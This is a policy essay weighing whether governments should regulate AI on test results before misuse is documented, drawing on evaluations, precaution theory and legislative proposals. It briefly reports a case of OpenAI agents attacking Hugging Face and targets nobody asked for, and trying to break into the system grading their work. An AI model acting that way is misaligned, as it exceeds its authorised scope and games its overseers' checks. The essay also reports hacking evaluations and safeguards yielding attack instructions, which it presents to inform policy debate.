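# Regulating AI on Test Results Before Large-Scale Misuse Is Documented

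## The question, the evidence and the terms

In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an AI model from the American company Anthropic had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No large-scale attack using the model was on public record at the time.

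Governments have to decide whether to act on findings like these before the harm has happened, how strongly, and by what process. The institute's test was a controlled evaluation, which measures what a model can do, or help a person do, under conditions the tester sets. Documented misuse is the recorded use of a model by real people to cause or attempt harm. Much of the argument over regulating advanced AI concerns the gap between what evaluations show and what misuse has been documented. The argument is sharpest over hacking and biological weapons, where a capable model might cause or enable very large damage.

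### Evidence, in order of closeness to harm

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge benchmark: a fixed set of questions with a score | The model holds knowledge that an attacker would need | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Simulated task: an artificial problem, such as an attack on a cyber range (a simulated computer network) | The model can chain many steps towards a harmful end | Whether it would succeed against a real target |
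| Uplift trial: an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not | How much better people do the task with the model than with their other tools (the uplift) | Whether real attackers resemble the participants |
| Test on real systems: work on software or networks in actual use | The ability holds up outside the laboratory | Whether anyone hostile would try, and with what result |
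| Single incident | At least one actor had the will and the means | How common such cases are |
| Repeated misuse | Attackers find the model worth using | Whether total harm has risen because of it |
| Large-scale harm | The danger is real | Which measure would have prevented it |

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, so they turn up in almost every argument about AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that began at a summit of governments, cites one on which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at solving problems in virology laboratory procedures. The report also lists ways in which such scores go wrong. A score can be too high because the model reached the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut or had met the questions in its training. It can be too low because the tester failed to draw out what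 the model can do. Outside parties have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than the tests before release had measured. These errors recur throughout the subject as false alarms, which treat something as dangerous when it is not, and missed dangers, which are real but do not show up in the test.

Results on simulated tasks depend a good deal on the simulation. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a 2025 hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one. The British range was a longer exercise, about 20 hours' work for a person, but it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already gained access to. Such results also go out of date quickly.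 A month later, a newer version finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

A regulator would most like to know a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. An uplift trial comes closest to measuring this. If people with the model do no better than people with an ordinary internet connection, a high benchmark score matters much less. But researchers can seldom run the trial on the task that worries them. Weapons treaties, national security law and the danger of publishing the results lead them to use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues add that the early trials were small, used participants who may not have been typical, and went out of date as models improved.

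Tests on real systems are less artificial than stand-in tasks. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. Researchers can run such tests because a program's owner can invite people to attack it. There is no lawful equivalent for biological weapons, so this intermediate evidence is missing, and anyone who argues from tests has to infer what would happen in the real world directly from stand-in tasks.

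The simplest form of documented misuse is a single incident. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Such a case refutes the objection that nobody would try this. It does not show what the same attacker could have done without the models, and the report came from the company that made them.

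Repeated misuse is stronger evidence, but its causes are still hard to identify. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal and state-sponsored groups use AI in their hacking, but are uncertain whether AI has increased the overall number or severity of attacks. A rise in recorded attacks might come from AI, better detection, or something else. Their evidence runs to December 2025, and by then nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out autonomously from start to finish.

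Evidence closer to harm is not necessarily stronger proof, though people who rank evidence this way easily forget it. An uplift trial has a comparison group, which incident reports lack no matter how many there are. The ranking also follows the order in which evidence becomes available. A developer can run tests before release, whereas incidents accumulate only afterwards, when some of the damage may be done. Finding no problems is weak evidence of safety in both cases, because the testers may have had too little time or access, and incidents may have been missed because nobody was looking.

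### Government action, in order of burden

A warning is the lightest action an official body can take. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which watches over the stability of the EU's financial system, issued one on 25 June 2026. It said that the leading models could carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, and that attackers would probably obtain comparable models eventually, through theft, leaks, open release or their own development. These claims go further than the British test alone could support, since the institute would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The board drew on its own analysis. Its warning placed no duty on any AI developer. The work fell to banks and their supervisors, and the European Central Bank had already asked the large banks it supervises for plans by 31 October 2026.

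Four kinds of action do bind developers, and each costs them and their users more than the one before.

*Required reporting* obliges a developer to hand over test results and notify the authorities of incidents, but leaves it free to release the model. The government gains information it might otherwise never see, because outsiders mostly do not know what developers saw go wrong in training and internal tests.

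*Required safeguards* are measures that limit misuse, such as filters on what the model will answer, monitoring of its users, or checks on who those users are. These measures also burden legitimate users. For example, people who look for software flaws to repair them use largely the same methods as people who look for flaws to exploit, so a filter that is too broad hinders defenders.

In a *staged release*, a developer opens the model to a limited group before the general public, or offers it only through an online service that the developer controls. This allows time to watch for problems, but it also gives some people access that others lack. In its warning, the European Systemic Risk Board objected to arrangements that would give access only to certain institutions or countries, arguing that they would fragment the EU's financial market.

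*Withdrawal or a ban* takes the model away from everyone, including the large majority of users who meant no harm. It is fully effective only while the developer still controls the model, because nobody can recall the copies once a company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run).

The dispute is over which evidence justifies which action. One person may think a benchmark score is enough to justify a duty to report, but that a ban is indefensible without repeated misuse. Another may hold that a single simulated attack justifies holding a model back, given what a real attack could do. Neither position follows from the test result alone, because each also depends on a judgment about how harmful false alarms and missed dangers would be, and how easily a government could reverse a mistaken measure.

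An if-then commitment is a rule, set in advance, that a given test result triggers a given protection. Several developers have adopted such rules for themselves, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put extra safeguards on new models under them. OpenAI and Anthropic did so without definitive proof that their models had reached the threshold requiring those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it could not rule out that further testing would show that its model had.

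### Weak and strong precaution

Adding safeguards when it is uncertain whether they are needed applies the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat is not by itself a reason to delay protection. The principle comes from environmental policy and has a weak and a strong form, which lead to rather different conclusions.

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992 and whose text appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity*. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. States are to apply this according to their capabilities. A government that accepts the principle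 must still decide whether the threat is serious, whether the evidence is more than speculation, and whether the measure is worth its cost.

The strong version comes from the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), produced by a three-day conference in Racine, Wisconsin. The convenor's copy is in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*. The statement covers "all human endeavors" and calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens harm, even if the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. It doesn't mention cost-effectiveness. Most important, it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than the public. It also requires an open and democratic process that considers all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

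Under the Rio wording, a government could not dismiss the British result merely because the range had no defenders, but it could choose a modest response. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to show that the model was safe, which may be impossible at present. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid particular harmful behaviours, and that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. Read literally, strong precaution would therefore come close to banning the most capable models, whatever the tests had found. Most practical proposals adopt only part of it, such as making the developer pay for the testing and argue the case for release.

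### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act applies a version of this thinking by putting extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, from Article 3(65), which has three parts. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on the model.

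The words "reasonably foreseeable" matter here because they allow a risk to count as systemic under EU law before any harm has been documented. They do not specify what makes an effect foreseeable, though a controlled evaluation is an obvious candidate. The code, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the harmful manipulation of people. Its signatories also acknowledge the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a full assessment. The code applies this principle mildly, in that developers should consider where the technology is heading when they identify risks and should keep their measures proportionate. This is much closer to the Rio version of the principle than to the Wingspread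 version.

The term "systemic risk" also has other meanings. The European Systemic Risk Board uses it for threats to the financial system. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs. Palumbo explains in *What makes a risk “systemic”?* that the EU's General Court interpreted the term in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, a related EU law on online platforms. The court took it to mean large-scale risks to society and rejected the analogy with finance. Its rulings can be appealed to the higher Court of Justice.

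### The evidence dilemma and three answers to it

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce useless or even harmful rules and entrench them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Slow lawmaking adds to the problem, since a major statute typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best models improve from month to month.

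The dilemma is much more serious for heavy measures than for light ones. A premature ban deprives people of a useful tool and may wrong a company, whereas a premature duty to report wastes some staff time but also produces some of the evidence whose absence created the dilemma. Regulators therefore have more options than "act" or "wait", although this does not make light measures sufficient, since a report does not stop an attack.

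There are three main positions in the debate. The first is that governments should act on credible test results before harm occurs, because waiting for proof could allow harm that is very large or permanent. The second is that governments should wait for documented harm before they restrict models, because tests under artificial conditions are a poor guide to what people will do and mistaken rules also harm people. The third is that governments should require testing now and take each further step only if tests produce results specified in advance, so that the burden on developers grows only as the evidence does.

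## The case for acting on test results before harm

People who want governments to act on test results do not have to believe that a test proves harm will follow. Their claim is that, for a few kinds of harm, a credible test is the best evidence anyone will get while there is still time to use it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Some harms that AI models could cause or enable would be very large, and nobody could reverse them.
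2. Documented harm arrives too late to prevent the first case, which may itself be a catastrophe.
3. Controlled evaluations can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it to do damage.
4. Safeguards, and the institutions that check them, take months or years to build.
5. A test finding can therefore be enough to justify government action, even with no record of misuse.

The argument depends on the fourth premise, because if banks could repair their networks in an afternoon, they could wait until somebody else was attacked first. About half a year passed between the British institute's result on Claude Mythos Preview and the deadline for large banks only to submit their plans, and the model was improving in the meantime.

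The conclusion does not settle how strong the action should be, and people who accept all five steps disagree about this a good deal.

### Why the existing evidence is a biased guide

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) contains the fullest argument against high standards of evidence. It responds to politicians and researchers who had called for "evidence-based" AI policy, including California governor Gavin Newsom. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from AI, on the ground that rules should rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the evidence now available is a skewed sample of the risks, so a government that acts only on it will keep neglecting the underrepresented ones.

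The record of AI problems is skewed partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A thin record may therefore reflect poor record-keeping rather than few problems.

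Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group and train it to stop, while subtler prejudices in its associations survive the training. This weakens the case for relying on tests as well as on incident records. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability. Anyone who relies on the third premise has to show that the test in question measures harmlessness better than those benchmarks did.

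An unprecedented danger has no record of past harm. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during its 1986 launch, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings they had. A dangerous system that rarely fails can have the same clean record as a safe one.

It also matters who does the research. Casper and colleagues point out that the field is mostly male and English-speaking, and that its work on fairness reflects Western concerns more than issues such as caste in India. They cite Birhane and colleagues (2022), who annotated 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that the values expressed were overwhelmingly about performance and far less often about user rights or ethical principles. Financial interests matter too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading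 AI conference. Five of the seventeen signatories of one prominent call for evidence-based policy, including a vice president of Meta, had commercial ties that the article did not disclose.

These biases are not equally relevant to hacking or biological weapons. The neglect of caste has little to do with whether a model can break into a bank. Selective disclosure and missing precedents matter much more because they could keep a serious danger out of the record, though they do not show that one exists.

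Casper and colleagues also accept only part of the argument's conclusion. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since measures such as registration and incident reporting (two of the 15 they list) produce the missing evidence. The paper therefore strongly supports compulsory reporting when evidence is limited, but offers much weaker support for keeping a model off the market.

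### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues think the demand for more evidence before regulating AI resembles earlier arguments about tobacco and climate change. They print three quotations without names and ask the reader to guess the sources. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

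This comparison draws on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Oreskes and Conway describe how industries facing regulation promoted biased science and then cited the resulting doubt as grounds for delay. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign but later broke with the company and came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

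The tobacco parallel is flawed because the tobacco industry was disputing documented harm. By 1965, doctors had already counted decades of deaths from smoking. Someone who wants governments to wait for documented harm from AI could consistently have supported strict tobacco laws in 1965. The similar wording also proves little, because "we need more evidence" is sometimes correct, and histories of doubt-mongering naturally consist of cases in which the danger was real.

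Fossil fuels are a closer parallel to AI, since in 1990 most of the damage from warming still lay ahead. The best argument for acting on test results before harm is one that Casper and colleagues mention only near the end, in a passage from Oreskes and Conway about early research on global warming and the ozone hole. In both cases, scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. This answers the objection that nobody should act on a forecast. But the ozone forecast concerned a chemical process, which happens regardless of anyone's intentions. AI misuse also requires a hostile person to choose to use the model, and a capability test does not measure how likely that is.

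I think the tobacco parallel still supports one fair demand, that people who would wait for documented harm say beforehand how much of it they would need to see before supporting regulation.

### Who wants early action, and what they ask for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent supporter of this position in 2026, and he came to it in stages. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained why he had earlier wanted only transparency laws. In his account, the danger was clear in outline in 2023 and 2024, but nobody knew what form it would take, so a statute might have missed the real risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary rules. He warned that under a rigid list of requirements, minor ones could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort.

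Mythos Preview changed his mind. He now wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presents unacceptable risks, the government should be able to block or reverse its release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. His evidence is mainly a demonstrated ability to hack. On biology he says only that the risks "may soon follow", so his proposal goes further than his evidence there. His scheme partly allows for this, because it requires testing, and a block would depend on the result.

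In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress in capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, during the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

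The essay proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

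Training would continue under this plan. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for work on making models behave as intended. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would add compulsory risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

Critics on opposite sides have questioned his motives. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He also objected to letting the industry police itself. Neither complaint addresses the five steps, but Karpf's is a good reason to have someone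 other than the developer run the tests and draw the conclusions.

Some supporters of acting before harm want the government to set binding standards and require independent evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for both. The accord that Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed the same month is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

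The proposals in Congress differ mainly in who could stop a model and on what grounds. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a model before release. The developer would generally have to adopt the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

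Anthropic's own draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The law firm adds that no harm on that scale has occurred, so the bill is a nearly pure example of acting before harm, with a halt based entirely on a forecast.

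Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January, is calling for legislation on the basis of a test. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had four undercover investigators ask four popular AI services for help planning a terrorist attack. All four gave detailed instructions within about 12 hours, Hassan said in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). She wants to bar companies from releasing models until they prove that their safeguards work, which puts the burden of proof on the companies, in line with the Wingspread statement. The result is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but poorer evidence of marginal risk, since a determined person might find some of the same material elsewhere.

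*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, states the view bluntly: "We can't wait until Americans are harmed to act." It proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies would check the safeguards while models were still being built.

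Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Their ban is a form of strong precaution because it would not depend on any test result.

### Why compensation may not be enough

An opponent can reply that tort law already deals with careless companies. A developer that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful without officials having to predict the danger.

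Damages can't compensate people who have died, and the threat of them works only when the company can afford to pay. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra, so the threat stops growing with the danger. Anthropic's framework would cover some developers with little more than $500 million a year in AI revenue. A $1 billion loss, the smallest that could justify blocking a model under its bill, would equal about two years of that revenue. The botnet Amodei describes would cause losses hundreds of times larger.

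In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written a few weeks after Mythos Preview became known, Dean Ball likewise argues that tort liability often deals badly with unlikely catastrophes. Ball also sees a political reason to act early, which is that frightened officials may impose far stricter rules than the problem needs after a dramatic incident. This argument should appeal even to people who dislike regulation.

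Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that liability alone cannot ensure safety, and that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

Companies can face liability before a catastrophe, however. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Such a suit could change a company's conduct early. But a court must then decide which safeguards are adequate, and according to the unsigned November framework, that is hard without agreed standards.

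### When is it too late?

The second premise is true of some harms and false of others. A company that loses data or a week's business suffers real damage, but it can usually recover, and other companies learn from the attack. The Hugging Face incident, the first widely known case, went much like this. It was small, people learned a good deal from it, and several of the bills in Congress followed it. The plan Newsom presented in November would also make companies disclose loss-of-control scenarios of this kind. Someone who favours waiting could say that the system worked.

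Supporters of acting before harm have two replies. The first, from Amodei, is that the damage was small because the agents were not yet very capable, so the next case may be worse. The second is that even a public warning led to little legislation. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. If Congress needs many months to act after an incident, requiring it to wait for one would lengthen an already long delay.

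The danger of acting too late is clearest in biology. Amodei notes in his June essay that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders and that a catastrophe could be much larger. But the tests are also least direct in biology, so the evidence for acting early is strongest for hacking, where recovery is more likely, and weakest for biology, where recovery may be impossible.

Supporters of early regulation argue that the risk of irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, since a government that holds back a model by mistake can release it later. This is mostly right, but delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei opens his September essay by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

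## The case for waiting for documented harm

A person can take the dangers of AI seriously and still want governments to wait for documented harm before restricting a model and everyone who uses it lawfully. Hacking and building biological weapons are already crimes and would remain so in the meantime. Four independent arguments support waiting: rules based on predictions tend to target the wrong thing and outlast their purpose, restrictions also harm people, a test result means little without a comparison, and societies learn mostly from their mistakes.

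### Rules built on predictions

In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering testing AI models before release. Ion Stoica, who chairs the technology companies Databricks and Anyscale, argued in Fortune (2026) that the approach "focuses on the wrong target". Lawmakers who regulate a danger before it appears have to guess what form it will take. Amodei gave much the same reason for wanting only transparency laws in 2023 and 2024.

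The best-known fight over such a rule took place in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and send their safety plans to the attorney general. It would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm from models they directly controlled, and required developers to have a way to turn those models off (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

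Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, while a large one would face strict standards even for its most basic functions. He wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on an analysis of where the most advanced models were heading. In a press release from the California State Senate, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis.

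When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, although people often cite the veto in favour of waiting. He objected mostly to the bill's use of the cost of building a model to decide which models to regulate. Cost is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, and a controlled evaluation is a better one, so his objection is a weak argument against rules that depend on test results.

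The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 came closer to the waiting position. They wrote, in the letter that Casper and colleagues quote, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, agreed at the time that this was broadly true but replied that ideally nobody would ever have such evidence. Casper and colleagues also quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. The lack of past data is a serious problem for predictions about losing control of AI, but a smaller one for hacking, where defenders have decades of records on how attacks unfold and what they cost.

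*We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026) bluntly argues for doing nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm, since rules about what might happen could stifle innovation and protect established firms. Basharzad was answering an open letter, signed by economists including Joseph Stiglitz and Tyler Cowen, that called for urgent action partly because AI might displace workers on a large scale. He replies that the evidence consists largely of forecasts. One survey, for example, found that four in ten employers thought entry-level roles could disappear within five years, but this measures employers' expectations rather than actual job losses.

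Waiting for documented harm is a defensible rule for job losses, because unemployment usually builds up over months, statisticians track it, and a government can still help people after it has started to rise. The rule does not work for an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen, where most of the damage might occur before anyone had documented it.

Basharzad's demand also doesn't specify what a regulator should look for. An analysis from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is more useful here. It argues that managing a harm requires being able to define it, detect it, and design a measure that works, rarely misfires, and costs less than the harm it prevents. A test result helps define and detect the harm but doesn't provide the measure, and a government that has only a worrying score may use whatever power it happens to have.

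There is less evidence that mistaken rules are hard to repeal, though John Semmens gave a reason to expect it in the Foundation for Economic Education's *Book Review* (1989). He argued that government rules have to be stable and standardised, because officials who can bend them can also abuse them. A statute with a fixed technical threshold would certainly become outdated in a field that changes every few months. But the American export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and a legislature can write an expiry date into a law. Semmens' worry about abuse fits that case better. The Economist, in a leader that Mint reprinted, complained that the government seemed to be making up the rules on the fly.

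### The people a restriction harms

Patients like Amodei's father die when a regulator holds up a drug that works, though regulation did not cause his own death. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, used such cases to build a general objection to precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that there are risks on all sides of a decision and that precautions create dangers of their own, so strong precaution gives no guidance. In a line quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018), he writes that strong precaution "forbids the very steps that it requires".

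In an earlier article, *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) describes three ways a precaution can cause deaths. It can deprive people of a benefit, as slow drug approval does. It can push them towards a substitute that is also dangerous, as a ban on nuclear power would push a country towards coal. And it can make them poorer, which tends to make them less healthy.

Sunstein's figures on arsenic in American drinking water show how much it can matter if the cost of regulation itself causes deaths. A proposed limit would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved as few as six lives annually, although in the worst case the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million it costs, without endorsing any of them. By those estimates, the new limit would have caused between 4 and about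 30 deaths a year. On balance it might have saved nearly 100 people a year or killed more than 20, so a government trying to avoid every possible harm could not use that rule to decide whether to adopt the limit.

Sunstein makes this objection only to strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Wingspread statement. He calls weak versions, such as the Rio declaration, "unobjectionable and important". His objection therefore applies to Senator Hassan's proposal to bar releases until companies prove that their safeguards work, and even more strongly to a permanent ban on superintelligence. It barely applies to a duty to report test results.

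Restricting AI models would most clearly hurt the people who defend computer networks. James Lewis, in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that much commercial software has exploitable flaws and that its makers face no safety requirements like those for cars. Models like Mythos can find these flaws so that people can fix them. Lewis thinks a government worried about AI and cybersecurity should require people to use such tools. How much this helps depends on whether defenders fix the flaws before attackers exploit them, which is a reason to give defenders access first.

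The Economist's leader warns that if regulators restricted several generations of powerful models to selected users, those few people would acquire great power. Everyone else would then have to adapt to a sudden jump in capability when the models came out, and societies cope better with gradual improvement.

The Economist also argues in its leader that a permanent block is unworkable because anyone can download and run open-weight models. China's best models were only months behind America's in the summer of 2026, and most of them were open-weight. The Economist expected Chinese developers to catch up with Mythos within a year. America could ban their models at home, but China's own market would keep the developers in business. "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (Epoch AI, October 2026) put open-weight models about half a year behind in hacking ability.

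A lasting ban by one country would therefore not work, but half a year is still useful to anyone with software to repair. The Economist supports an evaluation period followed by staggered release to trusted institutions, rather than waiting for harm. It would like industry bodies to do the technical work under government supervision, as they do in finance and electric power.

A different reply is that improving safety does not always slow progress. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, and that governments should adopt those while avoiding overregulation in the short term. If they are right, the argument from victims is a strong objection to bans but a very weak one to the lightest measures.

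### Sunstein's exception for catastrophes

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) also proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which allows precaution against catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases regulators might do best to follow maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that releasing a model could at worst lead to an engineered pandemic, while delaying it could at worst set medical progress back a year. Maximin favours delay, no matter how good the likely results of release are.

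Maximin's indifference to benefits is also its weakness. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made most sense when people care little about what they give up by playing safe, which is hard to say of a technology that might cure diseases. The rule also stops working if delay could itself lead to catastrophe, for instance if the delayed model would have helped contain a natural pandemic. In a later article, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein suggests that probabilities may be unavailable for AI, but he describes maximin as tempting, not obviously right.

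Even so, the exception is important because it covers the harms that worry supporters of early action. It applies best to biological weapons, and to hacking only where an attack could spread across systems that many people depend on, since insurers and companies have plenty of experience with ordinary break-ins.

### What the model adds

People who favour waiting say that a frightening test result is no reason to restrict anything until someone has shown the marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what attackers could already do. Suppose a criminal group breaks into 30 of every 100 networks it attacks with a new model. Keeping the model from the group would protect two networks in 100 if it managed 28 with older tools, but 25 if it managed only 5. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure what attackers could do without the model.

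In his CEPA article, Lewis applies this reasoning to Mythos, though he doesn't use the term. He considers the June controls irrelevant and the danger that prompted them overstated. Automated tools for finding software flaws have existed for years, and he thinks Mythos is only the latest, or perhaps the most publicized. He counts at least four other countries with hacking abilities equal or nearly equal to America's, and adds that China recently announced two or three programs that find flaws about as well as Mythos does. He sees most of the new risks from AI as incremental, and expects more false alarms, driven by public anxiety and by companies that use warnings as publicity.

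Much of Lewis's argument is plausible, but his comparison is mainly with states. A skilled intelligence service may gain little from Mythos, while a small criminal gang that could never have hired skilled hackers may gain a lot. Lewis says that America's advantage lies in the skill of its forces rather than their tools. If a lack of skill holds most attackers back, a model that supplies some of that skill could add considerable risk. He also mentions estimates that Mythos does in hours what other tools do in weeks. That difference is a large part of the danger for a defender who needs days to install a patch.

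Lewis goes too far when he writes that there are no real-world examples of the risk from AI. The intrusion reported in November 2025 is one example. The attacker used AI to automate most of the work, though the intrusion fell well short of a catastrophe.

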